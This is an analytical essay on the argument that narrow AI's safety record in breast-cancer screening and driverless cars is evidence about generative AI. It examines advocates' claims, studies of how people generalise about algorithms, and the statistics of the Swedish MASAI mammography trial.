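# False Precedent in AI Safety Arguments: Reasoning from Cancer Screening and Driverless Cars to Generative AI

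## What is the argument from narrow AI to generative AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to software that does things that ordinarily take human intelligence, but the systems it covers have little else in common. Narrow AI, or task-specific AI, does one defined job, such as scoring mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) for signs of cancer or driving a car in cities its operator has mapped. Generative AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, produces text, images or actions, and people use it for all sorts of tasks that nobody specified in advance. Mammogram-scoring software and driverless cars have a measured safety record, some of it very good. In public debate, people often cite that record as evidence about AI in general, including chatbots.

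In its simplest form, the argument is that AI finds cancers that doctors miss and drives more safely than people do, so AI is safe and worries about generative AI are overdone. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, made a version of it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, when a Facebook user asked him about Elon Musk's fear of AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* (2017), he pointed to safer cars and better diagnosis and concluded, "If you're arguing against AI then you're arguing against safer cars". But Musk was worried about superintelligent machines, and safer cars and better diagnosis offered no evidence about those. A later newsletter item, Unleash Prosperity's *Driverless Cars Could Save 30,000 Lives a Year*, calls it a paradox that public resistance to AI is growing as evidence of lives saved accumulates,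 and the evidence it gives is crash data from Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis.

### The unstated premise

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A narrow AI system, such as a mammogram reader or a driverless car, does less harm than people doing the same job.
2. That system is AI.
3. A chatbot is AI.
4. Therefore a chatbot is safe, and worries about it are overdone.

The conclusion does not follow, because the premises establish only that two things share a name and that one of them has a good record. The argument also needs a premise that its users rarely state, which is that whatever made the narrow system safe is present in the chatbot too. Passenger lifts are machines with an excellent safety record, but that is no reason to trust a chainsaw, which is also a machine but has none of the brakes and inspections that make lifts safe. Calling both systems "AI" makes the missing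 premise easy to overlook. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, treats the term as a brand that people have applied, in the last century and in this one, to an arbitrary collection of technologies.

The source is the system that the evidence comes from, and the target is the system that the claim is about. The source is a false precedent if it differs from the target in a way that matters to the claim. "False precedent" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, is a fair example. A 2016 commentary in Fortune, whose writers had worked on self-driving cars, listed Watson among the systems that diagnosed certain cancers more accurately than physicians. But according to Communications of the ACM, IBM lost billions trying to turn the quiz victory into a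 healthcare business.

A precedent can also be sound, or sound in part, and a change in workflow alone can be enough to stop part of it from carrying over. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes six German screening sites that used Transpara, a commercial mammogram reader. According to the manufacturer, their version had the same algorithm as the one in MASAI, an earlier randomised trial in Sweden. Because the task and the algorithm were unchanged, MASAI was a very close precedent, and its main result held up in Germany, where the software again led to the detection of more cancers. But MASAI had used the software to decide whether one radiologist or two should read an exam, whereas the German sites added it as an extra reader on top of the usual two. Recalls for further tests had stayed stable in MASAI, but in Germany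 the extra reader raised them from 689 to 838.

### How the three systems are built and used

A mammogram classifier learns from labelled examples of a fixed task. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* attributes the field's progress mainly to the huge archives of images and radiologists' assessments that screening programmes have accumulated. Transpara's developer used more than 200,000 mammograms, including over 10,000 biopsy-confirmed cancers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the software until its outputs match the known answers as closely as possible. The developer then checks the software on images held back from training. In use, the software marks suspicious regions and gives each exam a score from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* explains that scores of 1 to 7 mean low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate and 10 elevated,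 with roughly a tenth of exams receiving each score.

Each clinic decides what to do next. At the German sites, every exam with a score of 10 went to a meeting of radiologists, who decided whether to call the woman back. Of the 1,223 exams that the software flagged, 102 turned out to contain cancer, or about one in twelve, and the radiologists had to sort these from the false alarms. They also found 13 cancers that the software had scored too low, four of them aggressive.

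Driverless cars have many more parts. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the scene. Software trained on labelled images identifies cars, pedestrians and trees, and other software chooses a path around them. Missy Cummings, an engineer who advised the US road-safety regulator, describes this process and some of its failures in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In March 2023 a Cruise driverless taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The taxi's software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected the correct lidar reading.

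Much of what keeps a driverless car safe lies outside the car. When a power cut knocked out a third of San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and, when in doubt, stopped and requested confirmation from a remote team. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin writes that the requests came in faster than the staff could clear them and that stopped cars accumulated at the intersections, though none crashed and nobody was hurt.

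Developers of a chatbot do not start with a fixed task. They first pre-train a model on an enormous quantity of text, from which it learns to predict missing or following words. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that the model thereby acquires an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks it was not trained to do. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples and reward the kind of answer that human raters prefer. They then combine it with a chat interface, content filters, web access and other tools, and release the product. Users decide what to use it for, such as writing a children's story, a legal brief or a piece of code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of over 100 independent experts, calls such settings "open-ended domains", where developers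 typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use.

The border between narrow and generative AI is not perfectly sharp. If a developer trains a general-purpose model further on radiological images, Wang, Barocas and colleagues would still class the result as generative. Two products that both "use AI to find cancer" may therefore have quite different origins, and Transpara's results would not automatically apply to one built from a general-purpose model. The argument's unstated premise is also harder to satisfy than it first appears, because radiologists, remote staff and mapped streets all contributed to the good records, and none of them is a property of AI.

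### Four conclusions that people draw

People draw different conclusions about generative AI from narrow AI, and each conclusion needs its own kind of evidence. Some conclude that generative AI is safe, and others that it is beneficial, so people will die if it is delayed. Others argue that the methods that made narrow systems safe will also work on generative AI. Still others start from the failures of narrow systems and argue that generative AI will fail in the same way.

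Showing that a chatbot is safe requires a rate of harm for chatbots, in the uses people actually make of them, and something to compare it with. Crash data cannot provide this. The Unleash Prosperity newsletter reports Slotkin's advocacy of driverless cars and uses his work to answer doubts about AI, but his own claim is much narrower. He holds that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in the areas where they operate, and he declines to extend the finding even to Waymo's competitors, because they do not publish comparable data.

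The best-known claim that delaying AI causes deaths is in the investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", where he wrote that "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reproduces the passage in which he names car crashes and pandemics among the causes of death that AI could fix. In *Washington Should Let America's AI Flourish*, Ginn similarly cites a mammography study that found 20 percent more cancers to argue that AI should not need federal permission. Brian Williamson, a consultant, notes that an eight-week delay in breast cancer surgery raises the risk of death by 17%, and argues that if AI can improve access to care, holding it back will kill people.

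These arguments depend on how many lives the target technology would save, how many deaths it would cause, and how long a given rule would delay it. Williamson's figure measures the effect of late surgery, and he only supposes, with an "if", that AI would contribute. Ginn's evidence is better. It would be strong against a rule that treated all AI alike, since such a rule would delay mammogram readers too, but it has almost no force against a rule for chatbots. Transpara's clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, a federal permission, is also awkward for his conclusion. Experts told The Washington Times (2023) that an exact count of deaths against lives saved was impossible for AI as a whole, partly because so much of its use is hidden.

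A claim about methods is more modest, since someone can hold that chatbots are unsafe today and still think that the testing practices of medicine or aviation would improve them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, excludes self-driving cars from its scope as narrow systems, but it recommends that trials of AI's effects on mental health use cautious, graduated rollout, as clinical trials do. A claim about methods needs evidence that the method works on generative AI. Graduated rollout protects people only if the developer can detect harm in the early group and then stop. Developers cannot stop the rollout of a model that anyone can download because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, they cannot recall such a model once they have released it.

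The pessimistic version of the argument starts from failures. After describing driverless cars that drove into firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, Cummings predicts in IEEE Spectrum: "The same will be true for LLMs and other forms of generative AI" (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots). Unlike most of the optimists, she says what the technologies have in common. In her account, both make statistical guesses from training data and struggle when the world does not match it. But AI systems that read mammograms work on the same principle and have done well in trials, so we can't tell from this property alone whether a chatbot will succeed or fail.

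Evidence from failure can also go out of date. In 2023 Chatham House, the London policy institute, correctly warned that AI's victories at chess and Go did not prove it would succeed in safety-critical settings. But it then cited driverless cars, which were not yet deployed at scale, as proof of AI's shortcomings. Waymo's fleet has since driven more than 220 million miles. Anyone who treated the early failures of driverless cars as evidence against chatbots would now have to treat Waymo's record as evidence for them.

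### Reading the figures

Studies of cancer screening and driverless cars use a few standard measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, 115 women had a breast cancer that either the software or a radiologist detected. The software flagged 102 of them, a sensitivity of 88.7%. It cleared about 14,120 of the roughly 15,240 other women, a specificity of about 93%. The 88.7% figure somewhat overstates the software's sensitivity, because the 115 exclude women whose cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

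A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, usually at a level of 95%. For the 88.7% figure, it runs from 81.4% to 93.8%. The interval is much wider when the sample is small. Only 12 of the women had triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type, and the software flagged 8 of them, or 67%, with an interval from 35% to 90%. The software might therefore miss anywhere from about one in ten such cancers to about two in three.

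Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts harm, such as miles driven or women screened. A fleet with 20 crashes in 10 million miles has had twice as many crashes as a fleet with 10 in 1 million miles, but its crash rate is a fifth as high. The US government requires operators of driverless cars to report their crashes but, as Slotkin complains, not how many miles their cars drove.

A human benchmark is the rate of harm among people who do the same task in comparable conditions. Waymo compares 5 crashes that involved its cars and injured a pedestrian with a benchmark of 66 for human drivers. A fair comparison has to account for the minor bumps that companies report but ordinary drivers never mention to the police. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety first discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes, including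 duplicates and incidents in which the automation was switched off. According to Safe Home Alabama (2026), the institute found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

Those four cities are part of an operational design domain, the stated set of conditions (places, weather, users, equipment) in which a system is meant to work. A fleet that has driven 10 million miles, all of them on dry streets, has no safety record in snow. The Cato Institute's *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?* is enthusiastic about the technology but points out that Waymo's data cover only mapped city streets. Operators can also shrink the domain when something goes wrong. In June 2026 Waymo suspended highway driving after several of its cars entered stretches of road closed for construction.

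## Who argues this way, and why does it persuade?

Writers who argue this way usually set one system's good record beside a complaint about AI as a whole and leave the reader to connect the two. Few say outright that driverless cars prove chatbots safe. The Unleash Prosperity newsletter takes the usual approach in its paradox about "public resistance to AI". The resistance is paradoxical only if people resist AI because they think the cars are dangerous, and the newsletter gives no evidence that they do. Its best argument is about the cars alone, because crash data are good evidence against laws that block driverless taxis. The newsletter objects that New York, Massachusetts and other states have such laws, mostly to please the taxi lobby, though it concedes that Waymo has a "clear bias" as the operator of the cars.

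Brian Williamson, the consultant who cited the danger of delayed breast cancer surgery, states the inference openly. Writing for CEPA, a policy institute, he cites Waymo's crash rates and AI-assisted drug discovery, then declares that "The lesson is clear". He concludes that governments should apply the same safety standards whether a person or a machine does the work, and should drop the extra requirements that the European Union's AI Act places on high-risk systems. His strongest example is medicine, where a new drug has to pass clinical trials no matter how it was discovered, so a separate safety regime for drugs discovered with AI would mostly add delay.

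That reasoning works wherever an existing test covers the finished product. But Williamson also expects patients to consult AI about their health. Under his principle, the law would treat a chatbot that gives medical advice as it treats a person who gives it, so the chatbot would need a licence.

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer make the most detailed version of the argument in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. In 2017 the US Congress considered two bills that would have set national rules for driverless cars, and passed neither. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer argue that over 1,500 pending proposals on AI, including rules for leading AI laboratories and for what chatbots may say, repeat the mistake made with driverless cars. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train,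 evaluate and launch leading models.

Frazier and Thierer's best argument is about who should regulate. Fifty conflicting sets of state rules can slow down a national technology whatever its merits, whether it is cars or chatbots. Their safety argument is weaker because it depends on hindsight. They write that the evidence for driverless cars was already clear in 2017, but Waymo didn't debut publicly until 2018, and nearly all of its driving without a human at the wheel came after that. Legislators in 2017 had to decide without that record, much as legislators now have to decide about new generative models. Frazier and Thierer also write that "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance", which implies that a law about chatbots should wait for results from chatbots.

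Alex Immerman, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, only implies the wider conclusion. *Self-Driving Cars* (Immerman, 2025) calls Waymo's vehicles "social robots" and predicts that they will make people "happy to live alongside our social robot friends". This forecast of public feeling may well be right, but it gives no reason to think that the next robot will deserve the same welcome.

### The cost of delay

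Immerman's essay also includes the best argument in this debate, which he takes from the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin. Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment is working so well that it would be wrong to keep other patients on a placebo. In Immerman's words, "Human driving is a placebo; self-driving is the drug." On this view, a city that blocks Waymo is withholding an effective treatment.

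One can put the argument as a multiplication. Let *D* be the number of people who die each year in some activity, *s* the share of that activity that the new system would take over, and *r* the fraction of deaths it prevents. A year's delay then costs

*D* × *s* × *r* lives.

About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. If driverless cars prevented 80% of those deaths and drove every mile, a year's delay would mean 32,000 deaths, close to the 30,000 in the Unleash Prosperity headline. But no law Congress could have passed in 2017 would have put every American in a driverless car by 2018. If the cars had taken over 2% of driving, a year's delay would have meant 640 deaths, which is still a great many for a rule to cause. Frazier and Thierer recognise the problem, at least in part: "We cannot pin the blame for all those deaths on AV [autonomous vehicle] opponents." They write instead of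 an "invisible graveyard" of people killed by excessive caution, and this calculation gives a rough idea of its size.

The value of *r* is uncertain too, because the 80% comes from crashes on the streets where Waymo operates, and most of those crashes were not fatal. The argument is still strong for Waymo because researchers can measure every quantity in the formula, and *r* already includes the harm on the road as well as the benefit. Any crash that a Waymo car causes raises the same count that avoided crashes lower.

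The argument fails for AI in general because there is no single activity in which to count deaths. AI may save patients in breast clinics while other people die after taking bad advice from a chatbot, and neither a crash rate nor a detection rate can be used to compare the two. The comparison with a drug trial does not support the argument either. When researchers stop a trial early because a drug works, the result supports using only that drug, at the dose and for the illness they tested. The manufacturer's other drugs still need their own trials. Researchers also stop trials early when a drug is doing harm.

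Immerman's own policy proposal is appropriately narrow. He wants cities to admit any driving system whose maker can show, with "independently auditable data", that it has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same roads, and he would hold Waymo's competitors to the same standard. Applying that standard to chatbots would require much more evidence than Waymo's record supplies.

The journalist Kelsey Piper accepts the argument for Waymo but rejects its extension to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Please let the robots have this one*, an article in The Argument, she describes driverless cars as a cure for car accidents and attacks the cities that want to ban them, but writes that companies trying to build superintelligence "absolutely should not be allowed to do that". Her positions are consistent because she judges the cars by how they have driven,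 and nobody has a comparable record for a superintelligent machine.

Piper also describes people making the opposite mistake. In San Francisco, she writes, many who hate Waymo are really angry about the machine-made text and pictures in their social media feeds, but "you can't vandalize ChatGPT", so they harass the cars. This is her impression from talking to people, and a poll she reports suggests that it explains only some of the hostility. In the poll, 28% of Americans said their town should allow self-driving cars and 41% said it should ban them, mostly citing safety and trust. The Unleash Prosperity newsletter is therefore right that many people resist the cars themselves, and crash data might change those people's minds about cars.

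### Technologies that turned out safe

Some optimists take the whole history of technology as their precedent. In 2023 Marc Andreessen wrote that people have feared their own inventions since the myth of Prometheus, although fire made civilisation possible. In a public debate the same year, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that people had once feared writing, the printing press and trains. Neither set out a formal argument, but both imply that because people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, and AI is a new technology, people are probably overestimating its dangers.

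The examples are badly chosen, because fire, writing and trains all turned out well enough for people to keep using them. Critics call this survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter. Hydrogen airships are not on the list because the people who warned against crossing the Atlantic in them were right, and the food additives that turned out to cause cancer are missing too. A fair test would start with every technology that people warned about when it was new and count how many of the warnings came true.

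It is hard to say which side such a count would favor, since survivorship bias also hides cases that would help the optimists. Frazier and Thierer cite the writer J. Storrs Hall, who argues that overregulation and lawsuits killed off flying cars and cheap nuclear power. If he is right, some technologies are missing from daily life because people feared them too much. Survivorship bias therefore makes the optimists' list poor evidence, but it does not settle how dangerous AI is.

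A better reply is that engineers made many dangerous technologies safe by trial and error. After early engines caught fire, they added firewalls and extinguishers. Much of this is true, but it assumes that early accidents will be small enough to learn from, which people who fear superintelligence doubt. In this account, much of the safety also came from precautions. Frazier and Thierer, who are skeptical of regulation, accept that safety rules for cars reduced deaths and injuries, and they list seat belts and back-up cameras among the improvements.

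### Pessimists who reason from narrow AI

Missy Cummings, the engineer who advised the US road-safety regulator, states her inference as openly as Williamson does. In her 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, she writes that the AI in cars is based on "the same principles as ChatGPT". Immerman quotes Vincent Vanhoucke of Waymo, who also sees "lots of parallels between the conversational AI and the autonomous driving problem". Vanhoucke says Waymo models traffic as a kind of conversation, in which one car edges forward and another answers by stopping. Cummings treats the resemblance as a warning and Immerman treats it as an encouragement, but the resemblance alone supports neither conclusion.

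Cummings's case is strongest on failures that nobody foresees. A driverless car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun, and a language model may change its answer when the user reorders the words. Developers cannot list all such failures in advance. Her main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Experts at first blamed the drivers who rear-ended these cars, but by May 2022 the regulator had 758 complaints about two Tesla models. Cummings concludes that companies need to test their systems in the real world and that regulators should limit where and how those systems operate. She does not want a ban, and calls demands for even a pause in AI "irresponsible".

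Some of Cummings's evidence has not held up well. She opens with a total of at least 25 deaths, but it includes deaths involving driver-assistance features such as Tesla's Autopilot, which a human is supposed to supervise, so it was never a record of driverless cars alone. Waymo's record since then is also evidence against her view of driverless cars. She argued that a language model cannot learn about something new until that thing is common enough to appear in its training data, but a chatbot with web access can now look it up. Her advice on regulation has held up better. Waymo achieved its record under firm limits on where its cars may go, which is close to what she recommended.

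Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use evidence from narrow AI to predict how quickly people will adopt generative AI, not how safe it is. Writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and makes decisions about them on that basis. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety is a major reason, because complex models fail in ways that testers miss, as Epic's sepsis prediction tool did when hospitals began to use it. They predict that adoption will stay slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

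Narayanan and Kapoor go beyond analogy by explaining what causes the delay. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game harms no one. Driverless cars improved in a similar loop, as better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But the loop took over two decades because every round put people at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect generative AI to meet the same obstacle in any work where errors have serious consequences and simulation is a poor substitute. They also have some direct evidence from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers evidently did not expect.

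The obstacle is real where a hospital, a court or a regulator decides whether to adopt a system, but it hardly exists for a patient who describes her symptoms to a chatbot at home. Hospitals may well adopt generative AI much more slowly than their patients do. Narayanan and Kapoor report that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but reply that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The 3.5% figure is more than two years old and leaves out use outside work.

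Their examples also help correct the optimists' choice of precedents. People who cite narrow AI as proof of safety tend to mention mammogram readers and Waymo, but seldom sepsis prediction, which is also narrow AI.

### A count from climate policy

These are all single examples, and a determined reader could find as many on either side. The closest thing to a systematic count comes from climate policy, where companies and public bodies often defend AI's electricity use by saying that AI will reduce emissions. In *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), clean energy analyst Ketan Joshi identified 154 separate claims that AI reduces emissions in eight prominent sources, and sorted them by the type of AI and the evidence offered.

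Of the 154 claims, 150 concerned what Joshi calls traditional AI, such as software that forecasts wind or finds vegetation in satellite images. Only four concerned consumer generative AI such as ChatGPT, all from one 2023 Microsoft document. One was that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, helps developers write code up to 55% faster, but faster coding does not in itself reduce emissions. Yet generative AI accounts for most of the expected growth in electricity use. In scenarios by the energy company Schneider Electric, it uses six to fourteen times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030.

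The figure of four depends partly on how Joshi classified the claims. He counted narrow-purpose generative systems, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI. He also put 17 claims whose type was unclear in that group, although he judged that none of them involved consumer chatbots. Even if all 17 had, the total would be 21 of 154, or about 14%. The sample is also small and lopsided. Four of the eight sources come from Microsoft, and two are chapters of one International Energy Agency report. Because Joshi counted claims, a large saving counts the same as a trivial one.

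Campaign groups also had a stake in the result. According to *Big Tech's AI Climate Hoax*, by Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD), a consortium commissioned and published the report. In his announcement, *NEW REPORT*, Joshi thanks six organisations for their support, including Beyond Fossil Fuels, Friends of the Earth U.S. and CAAD. CAAD's headline overstates his finding by calling 74% of the claims "unproven". Joshi found that 74% did not cite a published academic paper, and a claim without such a citation can still be true. He has published his full list of claims, so anyone who doubts his sorting can redo it.

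Some of the claims Joshi examined look weak. Google representatives said that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, and the company repeated the figure in an April 2025 policy document aimed at the European Union. Joshi traced it to a 2021 blog post by the consultancy BCG, which had derived it from its experience with clients.

Joshi's count shows that in these sources the benefits come almost entirely from one kind of AI, while much of the harm comes from another. He quotes David Rolnick, who researches machine learning for the climate, as saying of the helpful AI and the power-hungry AI, "We can have the former without the latter." The count can't show whether companies blur the two kinds on purpose, as the word "hoax" suggests.

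### Why people generalise about AI

One reason people make this weak inference from one system to another may be that AI systems seem much alike to those who don't build them. The main evidence is in *Algorithmic Transference*, where Longoni, Cian and Kyung report 13 studies with 3,724 participants. They preregistered every study, fixing their methods and predictions before collecting the data.

In the first study, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half of them read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues call this greater readiness to generalise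 "algorithmic transference". They found gaps of about the same size in a nationally representative sample and among 202 people who worked or had trained in technology.

A further study with 502 participants tested why. People rated algorithms as more similar to one another than human employees are, by 5.60 to 4.46, and this difference accounted statistically for most of the gap in expected failures. Knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question quiz, made no difference. When researchers in another study told some participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common, the gap shrank to 4.64 against 4.45, which is within the range of chance. The gap also disappeared when a human made the final decision.

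The effect is modest, about half a point to a point on a seven-point scale, and the message about contractors came close to telling participants what to answer. Most of the studies also compared two algorithms that did the same job in different states, where some generalising is reasonable. Two other experiments tested slightly broader generalising. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) found that one algorithm's poor performance put people off unrelated ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes an experiment with 720 participants in which one chatbot's immoral act lowered people's opinion of chatbots in general. A human assistant's immoral act likewise lowered their opinion of human assistants, but across the paper's two experiments people judged AI more harshly.

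All of this concerns failure, but the hopeful argument also requires success in one area to raise trust in others. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested something close to that in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant for three unrelated tasks, in random order, and fixed its accuracy at 30% for spotting grammatical errors, 60% for planning a trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures. After each of ten rounds per task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher than others did began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

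Good impressions therefore carry over, at least between the tasks of a single assistant. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same assistant did all three, and a system that does one thing well can reasonably be expected to have a better chance of doing another. This inference is much less reasonable for two systems from different developers, such as a mammogram reader and a chatbot. The researchers also estimated a single average effect for good and bad impressions, so their result does not show whether good impressions carry over as much as bad ones.

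Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose in *Human Learning about AI* that people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, and expect it to find difficult what people find difficult. Success on a hard task therefore impresses them more than success on an easy one. This is a sensible rule for judging people. Suppose a strong pupil solves an easy problem 95% of the time and a weak pupil 80%, while on a hard problem the figures are 60% and 10%. If a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak, solving the easy problem raises the chance that he is strong from 50% to only 54%, but solving the hard one raises it to 86%. The rule misleads when a task that is hard for people is not hard for the AI system.

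Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5, now an old model, solved 82% of them, and the average person solved 67%. ChatGPT did no better on the problems that people found easy than on those they found hard, but the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse as problems became harder for humans. Their predictions fell about half as steeply as those of another group, who predicted a person's answers. Learning that ChatGPT had solved a hard problem raised the participants' confidence in it more than learning that it had solved an easy one.

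This may be why mammograms make a persuasive precedent. Radiologists train for years to read them, so a machine that reads them well seems clever in general, and people would expect a clever machine to handle a conversation too. This explanation is plausible but untested. Dreyfuss and Raux studied one model on one kind of problem, and none of these experiments showed people a successful narrow system and then asked them about a generative one.

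A second experiment tested how such beliefs affect decisions. Participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI system, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. Humans were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI was right on 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI. Yet when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants were giving the AI every problem by the end, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the same AI as a plain black box.

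People misjudge failures by the same rule. Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, is usually helpful but sometimes answers the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real examples of its mistakes. Half saw mistakes a person might have made, such as explaining where to install a car seat when the user had asked which brand to buy. The other half saw answers that were just as useless but much stranger. Afterwards, 49% of the first group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of the second.

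## What has been shown about AI in cancer screening?

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial. Most earlier studies ran software on archived mammograms. When the software flagged a woman whom radiologists had cleared years ago, researchers couldn't be sure what a further examination would have found, because she had not been called back. The MASAI researchers used the software on women as they came in for screening, and chose at random whose images it would score.

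### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam, as European guidelines recommend. In the AI group, one radiologist read the exams that the AI system Transpara scored from 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two radiologists read those it scored 10.

In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer assigned each woman to the AI group or the control group after the radiographer had taken her images, so neither she nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists knew because they could see the software's scores. Before each session they rolled a die, and read exams from the control group on a 1, 2 or 3 and from the AI group on a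 4, 5 or 6. The software also marked suspicious areas on exams that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists had to look at the images without the marks first. Exams with the top 1% of scores carried an extra flag, and the radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The main danger was that one radiologist would miss cancers that two would have caught. The researchers therefore planned a safety check after 80,000 women, and could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group, so they continued the trial.

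*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) later reported results for the whole trial. Screening detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, at 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, with a confidence interval from 9% to 51%. The number of false alarms was nearly the same, at 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Lång and colleagues had estimated that the reduction for the first 80,000 women alone was equal to 4.6 months of one radiologist's working time.

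### The "12% reduction"

Finding more cancers helps women only if it changes what happens to them later. MASAI's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 women) and 1.76 in the control group (93 women). The ratio of these rates is 0.88, the source of the widely reported "12% reduction".

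Chance alone could easily produce the 12% reduction, which is a gap of 11 between two small numbers, 82 and 93. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, still put the 12% in the headline of its press release, *MASAI RCT* (2026). A breast radiologist writing for Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) also treated the reduction as real and called it clinically relevant.

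The arithmetic is short. For two rare events in groups of about equal size, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

√(1/82 + 1/93) ≈ 0.15.

The logarithm of 0.88 is about −0.13, and the range within 1.96 standard errors of it runs from −0.43 to 0.17. Converted back from logarithms, that range is 0.65 to 1.18, the confidence interval that Gommers and colleagues published. The data are therefore compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers in the AI group to 18% more. The p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two ways of reading were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 41% of the time.

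MASAI still succeeded, because its main aim was more modest. The researchers wanted to test whether they could cut the reading by almost half without missing many more cancers, which is called a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the trial ruled out an increase that large. To show a reduction, the whole interval would have had to lie below 1. Lång and colleagues had listed superiority as a secondary hypothesis, and the results did not confirm it.

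With a margin of 15% instead of 20%, the same data would have failed the test. Lång and colleagues explain the 20% only as a balance between the radiologists' workload and the number of interval cancers. At the Swedish rates, a 20% increase would mean about one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. A health service must make a value judgement about whether to risk that to reduce its reading by 44%, and a country with plenty of radiologists might reasonably decide against it.

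A true reduction of 12% is still entirely possible, and the best single estimate from MASAI is that the AI group did slightly better. But at these rates, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a reduction of that size.

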